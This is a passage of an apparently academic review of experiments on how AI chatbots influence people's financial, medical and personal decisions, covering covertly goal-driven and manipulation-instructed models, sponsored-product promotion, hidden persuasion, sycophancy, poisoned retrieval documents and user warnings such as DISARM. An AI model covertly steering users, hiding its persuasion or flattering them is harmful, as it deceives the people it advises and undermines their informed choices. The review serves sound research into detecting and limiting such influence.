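In the finance task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they chose between two invented sleep supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. This was a small preference-sensitive decision, since people differ in whether they would rather fall asleep sooner or avoid waking up groggy.

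To measure the process, an AI judge counted eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. The list of cues does not include omission or one-sided framing, so a reply about prostate surgery that left out the risk of urinary leakage would not be flagged for it. A low count of cues is therefore weak evidence that advice is fair.

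The model had its clearest effects in finance, where both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and led more of them to stake their bonus. In public policy, both versions again changed more people's minds than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition. The effects were weakest in health. Only the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and the version given only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version made people measurably more willing to pay for a supplement.

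According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers suggest that safety training made the model cautious and repetitive about health. Participants in the health task also found it less knowledgeable and less engaging. Such training would help protect the man with prostate cancer only if his chatbot's model had similar training and the operator had not found a way around it. The health task, which used invented sleep supplements, is also a poor stand-in for a decision about cancer, because a patient with cancer may be much more anxious for guidance.

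More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, yet people changed their minds about equally often with or without that instruction. IBTimes UK quotes the researchers as concluding that there is "no clean mapping" between the two measures. A developer therefore can't use a count of cues to estimate how much its chatbot influences people. It still has a reason to reduce the count, because process harm doesn't depend on whether the manipulation succeeds.

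The researchers call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy, acknowledging that it captures influence but not harm. Someone may have moved money into the risky fund because of a fair argument, and either fund could be a reasonable choice for some people. The size of the influence also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so results from British or American users may not hold elsewhere.

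### Two funds, one of them always worse

An experiment can show that steering hurts people only if one of the options is worse whatever the person values. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed such an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and chose an amount, from 15 to 100 units, to invest each time. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented stock index and differed only in their fees. The final balance determined part of their real payment.

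Fund A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every purchase and 3% of the final value. Someone who invested x units per period therefore ended up with:

- Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G
- Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

G is what six regular contributions of one unit would have grown to without fees. It is the same for both funds, so movements in the index can't change which one pays more, and a cautious investor should choose the same fund as a bold one investing the same amount. Fund A is better for anyone investing less than about 66.7 units, and fund B for anyone investing more. With 40 units, fund A returns 34.58G and fund B 32.98G. With 100 units, fund A returns 89.18G and fund B 91.18G.

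The difficulty is that each fund has one attractive fee. Without advice, 64% of investors chose correctly, when guessing would have produced 50%.

Other investors could consult an adviser that had been randomly assigned one of the two funds to promote. Some had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, described only as an AI adviser. Others had the same chatbot, presented as a service of their bank, and learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group chatted with a human participant who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. A smaller group had human advisers who said they did this work for a living. The 3,700 participants included 2,300 investors, as well as the human advisers and the people playing the bank.

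| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Human without professional experience | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. They gave it no arguments for the worse fund, so it had to come up with its own. Investors most often sent the chatbot a single message.

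The chatbot clearly influenced people more than the amateur advisers did, in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because they had only 200 clients, and chance could easily explain why they were slightly less persuasive than the chatbot when promoting the worse fund. Still, a cheap model seems to have done at least as well as the paid professionals at selling that fund.

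The reason for the chatbot's advantage is less clear. It wrote longer answers and discussed fees more often than the human advisers, but neither difference accounted for the advantage. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness without being told who had written them. It gave the chatbot's transcripts higher scores, and these accounted for much of the advantage. A model from a second company gave similar results. But an AI model may be a poor judge of what persuades people. Investors also knew whether their adviser was a machine, which could have affected how much they trusted it.

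As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, bad advice only slightly lowered people's opinion of the adviser. On a five-point scale, investors rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot at 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one.

### When access to a chatbot does more harm than good

These results make it possible to estimate how often a chatbot can promote the worse fund before people would do better without it. Promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. Promoting the worse one lowered it by 29.3 points. If q is the probability that the chatbot promotes the worse fund, access to it changes the share of correct choices by

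23.6(1 − q) − 29.3q

percentage points on average. This is positive only while q is below 23.6/52.9, or about 0.45. A chatbot that promotes the worse fund a quarter of the time would still raise correct choices by about 10 points. One that promotes a fund at random, as in the experiment, would lower them by about 3.

The break-even value of q depends heavily on how well people choose by themselves. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because many people look for the lowest management fee. The neutrally presented chatbot added 7 percentage points when it promoted the right fund and subtracted 39 when it promoted the wrong one, so the break-even value for this group is about 0.16. Among investors for whom fund A was better, only 28% chose correctly without advice. The chatbot could add 46 points or subtract 12, which puts their break-even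 value at about 0.79, so they can gain even from a chatbot that is often wrong. These figures are less precise because they rest on smaller groups, but it makes sense that the better people choose alone, the more often an adviser must be right to improve their choices.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that every mistake is equally bad, but losses in the experiment varied widely. An investor who put in 15 units lost about 26% of their final balance by choosing the worse fund. One who put in 100 lost about 2%, and one who put in 66 lost almost nothing.

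It also assumes that the alternative to the chatbot is no advice. Someone who would otherwise have asked a loyal and competent adviser could lose more by using the chatbot. It further assumes that the chatbot promotes the worse fund equally often to people who would have chosen well and people who would have chosen badly, and that users do not learn which chatbots to avoid. The last assumption is fairly realistic for advice whose results take years to appear. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with difficult questions, people who never saw the correct answers did not learn which chatbot to trust.

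A value of q below 0.45 would not make a chatbot acceptable. A doctor who took bribes to recommend the wrong treatment to one patient in four might still do more good than harm overall, but she would wrong the patients she misled, and the overall benefit would not excuse that.

### Whether telling users protects them

Investors were no more sceptical of a chatbot when its owner stood to gain, contrary to what Greubel and colleagues had expected. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% of investors who knew of the bank's interest chose correctly, compared with 34% of those who had heard of no such interest.

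The disclosure, though, told investors only that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, not which fund would earn it or how much it was worth. They couldn't tell whether to discount the advice or accept it, and accepting it was right in half the cases. A message such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose fund A" might have worked better. Disclosures outside experiments are often similarly vague. A company may disclose only that it "may receive compensation" from some of the firms it recommends.

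In the experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
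|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first in neutral words | 27% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 41% |

Picking books at random would have produced 20%. Putting sponsored books first therefore did little, and most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The five models did not differ significantly.

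In the fourth group, the researchers warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled every sponsored book. More than half of the group still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unlabelled group could be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. Labels may help a little, but they fell far short of cancelling the chatbot's persuasive effect.

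Many people also failed to connect the label with the chatbot's behaviour. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the system had favoured any products, and which. They scored each answer by the share of named products that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average score was 18% with open persuasion, 35% with labels and 10% when the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion. People bought sponsored products less often when the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, but still nearly twice as often as with the search page, and they were unlikely to notice the bias.

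This experiment can't show that the chatbot harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader who saw the label may have reasonably decided that the book sounded good anyway. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the rest. After learning the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, about another 5% of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot exchanged their book for the dollar. This share was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they later felt they needed to know.

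### Warnings that worked

Both of those disclosures told people about a commercial interest, but telling them that the chatbot is meant to persuade them may have more effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares an unlabelled persuasive chatbot with two kinds of notice. One showed the European Commission's official badge for AI-generated content and explained that the user was talking to a machine. The other warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and repeated the point in a banner during the conversation. Disclosing the persuasive aim reduced persuasion, as the paper's subtitle reports. This result is useful to regulators because the AI Act's general transparency duty requires only that users be told they are talking to an AI.

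Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and exposed the chatbot's tactics as it used them. Their 488 participants each picked a topic they felt unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the chatbot's third reply to warn that it could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tags each reply that contains emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting them and the hidden aim it may serve.

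People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable. Their intention to follow the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot. In both groups, people's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points over the conversation.

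The table sets the three disclosures with published figures side by side.

| What users learned | Measure | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's bonus depends on your choice (Greubel and colleagues) | Chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it | 66% | 65% |
| The chatbot promotes some books, and these have labels (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) | Chose a sponsored book | 61% | 56% |
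| This phrase uses this tactic to serve this aim (Smith and colleagues) | Movement towards the harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

The experiments are consistent with the idea that disclosure works when it is specific, arrives during the conversation and identifies the manipulation itself, but they also differ in other ways. DISARM's participants rated beliefs, while participants in the other experiments chose products. DISARM's warning also came from the interface, not the adviser. The source may matter, because in Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisers, people followed bad advice less often when a note from the researchers, rather than the adviser, disclosed the conflict of interest. Nobody has yet compared these kinds of warning in a single experiment.

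DISARM also had access to the chatbot's plans, an advantage that no real product would have. The chatbot chose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed them, so DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation in the text. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. A clinic chain that wanted to steer patients would be unlikely to publish its chatbot's plans, and outside tools can't yet reliably identify the tactics without them.

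The study also didn't include an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether people who see such warnings reject only bad advice or become suspicious of all advice. General suspicion is a serious possibility, because participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less after the study than before it. A man who dismisses an accurate account of monitoring because warnings in his chat window made him distrust chatbots is no better informed than one who believes a slanted account.

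Awareness didn't make most users resist strongly either. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people using DISARM, and 40.5% contained no resistance. People disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4% of messages but questioned its motives in only 4.6%. Users who objected to the content tended to change their beliefs less, although they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

### Restricting the adviser

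Warnings rely on users to protect themselves, and the alternative is to limit what the chatbot may do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. When the researchers' instructions allowed lying, the models could move average belief substantially in either direction. Participants rated a model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than one that debunked it.

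Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the damage. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Unlike a label, these safeguards do not require the user to do anything.

Requiring accuracy works well against conspiracy theories because it is hard to argue for them without saying something false. It works less well when each option has real advantages. In the DeepMind study, the version of Gemini with only a covert goal was instructed not to invent information or deceive people, yet it still led more people to move their money than the cards did. A chatbot could promote index fund B by truthfully praising its lower management fee, even to someone who should choose fund A.

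Accuracy also depends on the documents the chatbot reads. *The Illusion of Choice* tested systems that look up documents before they answer. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the system to reframe the evidence it found. People who relied on it made correct decisions up to 50 percentage points less often. When AI agents made the decision in a person's place, the drop was up to 28 points. Handing the decision to a second AI system may reduce the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

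### What is left of a norm built on disclosure

The experiments with funds and books suggest that informed consent relies too heavily on disclosure, but part of the case for disclosure still holds. A patient who is told that surgery carries a risk of paralysis and goes ahead has still decided knowing the risk. Likewise, users are entitled to know who pays for the advice they receive, and some will reasonably accept the advice anyway.

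This defence applies better to the book buyers than to the investors. Someone who picks a labelled book may like it, but nobody has a reason to want the fund that pays less in every case. The disclosure therefore failed to protect the 65% of investors who chose that fund after learning of the bank's interest.

The results are also a problem for the view that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent. The labels in the book experiment were prominent and the warning was explicit, so by most standards people had that opportunity, yet many did not recognise that the chatbot was steering them. Bromwich and Millum could answer that the company had not concealed anything, and so had not controlled the decision through fraudulent disclosure. But a company that conceals nothing can still control the decision by other means, such as instructing a model to persuade. Disclosing the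 sponsor therefore meets one requirement of consent without ensuring that the consent is voluntary.

Financial regulators have already drawn a similar conclusion about human advisers. As Greubel and colleagues explain, American brokers can't satisfy their duty to act in a retail customer's best interest through disclosure alone. They must also consider costs and reasonable alternatives, and they breach the duty if they recommend the more expensive of two otherwise equal products. European law forbids firms to give staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product. This seems right, because such an instruction in a system prompt serves the same purpose as a sales commission, and the experiment suggests that it is more effective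 than a commission paid to an amateur.

They also propose a screen for products like the worse fund. If two products offer the same benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one without recording a reason specific to the client. They suggest that unusually low satisfaction could also prompt an audit, but this would be a weak warning sign, given how satisfied investors were with bad advice.

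Such a screen can protect an investor because a computer can work out which fund is worse. It cannot do the same for a preference-sensitive decision, such as the choice between surgery and monitoring, so an auditor checking only the recommendation could not tell that anything had gone wrong. A rule for such decisions would have to forbid the instruction to favour an option.

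## Experiments on ordinary use of chatbots for advice

In the experiments with funds and books, researchers told the chatbot which option to promote. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such instruction when someone asks it about a quarrel or a symptom, but its advice can still be biased by how the developer trained the model or how the user worded the question.

### Chatbots that side with the user

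Training on human ratings can teach a model to agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what advice-seekers have done or plan to do. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, they tested the models between March and August of that year. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

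The models responded to three sets of texts:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all with the verdict that they were
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pretending to have sent some documents

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), and a relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero by design. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, compared with 39% for people.

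These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up most of the replies to the general requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways. The forum result is harder to interpret because the models had to give a bare verdict, and random guessing would also have favoured the writer about half the time. That result alone can't show whether a model favours users or judges conflicts badly.

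Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They checked that the approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do without such instructions.

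People who received approval felt more certain that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again.

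The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, and a chatbot that condemns every user isn't an example of honest advice. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval, so developers can't assume that a chatbot avoids taking sides by expressing no opinion.

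Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy (Fortune, 2026). The rates for 2025 models may therefore overstate how sycophantic current models are, but the experiments still show how a chatbot's approval can affect users.

### How agreement can steer a choice

Suppose two men with the same prostate cancer consult the same chatbot. One writes that he is leaning towards surgery, the other towards monitoring, and the chatbot tells each that his instinct is sound. They get opposite advice based on the same facts. Each believes he decided for himself and that an independent adviser confirmed his choice, although his initial leaning may have come from a brother's bad experience or a sleepless night.

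A chatbot can respect users' autonomy without approving of their choices. A doctor can respect a patient's choice without calling it wise, and she should tell him if she thinks he has overlooked something. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. In a medical decision, a similar reply would leave out the case for the other treatment. Users are also unlikely to notice, since participants in the preprint described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

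Users can also get a chatbot to agree with them by asking it to. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an investment experiment with 374 people. LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* describes the design. Participants chose between an ordinary stock market fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the options' names. They then reconsidered using a search engine, a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, or neither. Their final payment depended on their choice.

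Damm and colleagues found that people using the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it than people using the search engine. They also found that users could prompt even an unbiased chatbot to validate what they wanted to believe. So a chatbot that helps a hesitant saver understand the jargon may also help an overconfident one ignore a risk.

An auditor who tested such a chatbot only with neutral questions would miss the bias, which appears when someone asks a leading question such as "Why is surgery the right choice for me?" and gets a list of reasons for surgery. An adviser can answer that question honestly and also give the reasons for monitoring.

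### Disagreement that people accept

People don't always choose the adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, three chatbots gave advice tailored to the participant's values. In one, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would see these recommendations:

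| Recommendation | Reason | Chosen as the adviser to ask, across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular chatbot appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking people what they would do, so some participants may simply have agreed with the third chatbot. They also measured whom people would consult, which is weaker evidence than whose advice they would follow.

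The preference disappeared when participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks. Participants also refused all three chatbots more often as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% of choices about whom to consult to 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting a chatbot act for them.

The results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose disapproving chatbot told people they had behaved badly, while Park's third chatbot disagreed about what to do without blaming anyone. A developer who wants to reduce flattery without losing users could try Park's approach. For example, a chatbot could tell a man who leans towards surgery for his family's sake that monitoring might also help his family by sparing him months of recovery.

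But reasons that match a person's values can support almost any recommendation. A clinic's chatbot could ask the man what he cares about and then present surgery as the way to achieve it, whatever he answers. This resembles what Emanuel and Emanuel's interpretive doctor does, except that the chatbot's recommendation was settled before it asked about his values.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

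The best evidence on real medical decisions comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June and early July 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some outpatients access to a chatbot when they booked an appointment online. The groups differed only in access:

- **Chatbot offered (5,828 visits).** Patients received a link to a chatbot set up to ask about their symptoms, interpret their concerns and give general medical information. It reminded them that it did not replace a doctor. It had no instruction to favour any treatment.
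- **No chatbot, same doctors (5,838 visits).** These patients saw doctors who also saw patients from the first group.
- **No chatbot, other doctors (6,010 visits).** None of these doctors' patients received the link.

Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access to it. Most described symptoms and asked what was causing them. They mentioned medication in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot raised each subject in nearly 60% of its replies.

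When the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. But it attached warnings to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, 88% of those of antibiotics and 70% of those of other medicines.

The visits changed in the same direction. The table compares patients who had access to the chatbot with patients of the same doctors who did not. Its last column shows the estimated effect on those who used the chatbot.

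| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription (87% of visits) | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test (23% of visits) | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks* | −1.2 points | −7 points |

*Only weak statistical evidence.

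To get the last column, Chen and colleagues in effect divided the effect of the offer by the share of patients who took it up (4.6/0.171 is about 27). This assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. The estimate applies to the kind of patients who used the chatbot, who were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Doctors did not change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, which suggests that it influenced care through the patients who had access. Total spending did not measurably change, because lower spending on medicines offset higher spending on tests.

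Whether the chatbot was steering patients or informing them better depends partly on the treatment. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, and a consultation at this hospital lasts about nine minutes, so the chatbot may have told patients about side effects that nobody else had time to mention. But patients also need to hear about the disadvantages of tests. A PSA test can lead to a biopsy and then a difficult choice about surgery, and a chatbot that recommends tests without reservation doesn't tell patients about that risk. Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off overall.

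Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance between tests and medicines to developers' caution, which protects patients but also protects companies from lawsuits. A company may be blamed for a harmful drug recommendation, while patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. Six other models showed the same pattern when given the patients' opening messages. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but the figure for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that medical evidence alone can't explain such a wide range. But some of the range reflects how they classified the answers, since they counted "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation without caution.

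Patients and doctors gave different accounts of the conversations that followed. Patients offered the chatbot were somewhat less likely to call communication with the doctor very smooth, and 83% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of other patients. Among doctors who saw patients with access to the chatbot, 37% called communication very smooth, compared with 31% of other doctors. They were also more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly. The survey included only 171 doctors, so these differences among doctors could be due to chance.

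Doctors and patients both reported less compliance when patients had access to the chatbot. Of the patients with access, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no clear difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered. The chatbot may have made patients more willing to question advice without making them less likely to act on it, and questioning a prescription is not in itself a problem for informed consent.

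### When the model is right and the user is wrong

A chatbot can also fail people without favouring any option, as happened in the study of medical chatbots that Mourão and Juliasse cite. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

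The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 65% | 49% | 56% |
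| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The table shows two separate drops in performance. The models did worse in conversation partly because people told them too little. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. Participants also often failed to pick out the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions correct.

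Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models are more accurate, and one that asks good questions could reduce the first loss. The second may be harder to fix, because it occurs after the chatbot has given the right answer. Developers can't find it by testing models on medical exams, and simulated patients didn't reveal it either. When Bean and colleagues had AI models play the patients, the models named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than human participants did. But the human participants were only acting out an illness. Someone with an actual headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to read carefully.

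### How often people follow personal advice

People who fail to pick out the right answer may still act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 2,302 people talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

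Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Higher stakes did not measurably reduce this share, which was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. However, the researchers used an AI model to estimate the stakes, and most of the problems were fairly minor.

The trial detected no lasting benefit from the advice. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. This result concerns general well-being, and the trial did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. It also had no comparison group that went without a conversation. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped these messages from reaching participants.

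The 75.6% figure is self-reported. Many people may have wanted to seem cooperative, or may have counted advice to do something they had already planned. The high figure for hobbies suggests that people readily say they followed a chatbot's suggestion, whatever the subject.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) is a useful check because it measured what people did with money. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their decisions. The researchers had told the model to discuss the donation but not which choice to favour, so its advice may not have pushed people in a consistent direction.

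### Disclosure, understanding and voluntariness without a sponsor

Cheng and colleagues tested the most obvious disclosure, telling people that advice comes from an AI. In their second experiment, everyone read AI-written replies, but some participants believed that a person had written them. Those who knew the source was an AI trusted it less and thought its replies were worse, but approval influenced them just as much. It might help more to tell users about the chatbot's tendencies, such as siding with users more often than people do. Cheng and colleagues suggest such notices but did not test them.

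The hospital experiment also points to a conflict of interest that users are unlikely to suspect. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits gains from the chatbot's caution about medicines, even though no sponsor paid for it. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time of the experiment listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. Patients will probably not find those guidelines, so the developer should tell them directly that the chatbot's caution serves the company as well as them.

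On **understanding**, none of these studies measured whether people grasped the main risks and benefits of each option. Bean and colleagues came closest, finding that users often missed a correct answer on the screen. In Sichuan, 23% of the doctors whose patients had access reported that patients understood their condition very well, compared with 19% of other doctors, but these are doctors' impressions and the difference could easily be due to chance.

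The implications for **voluntariness** are less clear, because these chatbots influenced people without anyone deciding which way to steer a particular user. The outpatients may have become less influenced by their doctors but more influenced by the chatbot. This would leave them better able to decide for themselves only if they can question the chatbot as readily as they question their doctors.

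Regular use may also change whom people want to ask for advice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and some were assigned to discuss personal matters. The experience shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to with personal problems, even when they had not chosen this kind of support. Someone who consults a chatbot about his cancer may therefore be acting on a preference that earlier chatbot conversations helped form.

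## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask chatbots of their own accord, whereas people in an experiment talk to a chatbot because a researcher has asked them to, often about a problem the researcher chose. The records rarely show what happened afterwards. Surveys can also include people who never use a chatbot, but they record only what people say about themselves.

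### How often people ask what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. An AI model classified roughly 6% of these, or about 38,000, as requests for personal guidance, meaning that the user wanted to know what to do and not only the facts. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

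Some users asked about drug doses, immigration, infant care or debt, and some said they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without telling Claude.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 9% when users didn't push back and 18% when they did. This increase is a problem for informed consent because objecting is one of the few ways a user can test advice. If the man with prostate cancer questions a recommendation and the chatbot changes it without a new reason, he learns nothing about whether the original advice was sound.

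Anthropic trained its next models on artificial conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic does not know how much of the improvement came from this training.

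### Potential and actual harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for a wider range of harms. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values, and it measures the potential for each.

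| Measure | What the conversation could do | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Leave the user with a false picture of reality | The chatbot confirms that government agents are following the user | 0.048% |
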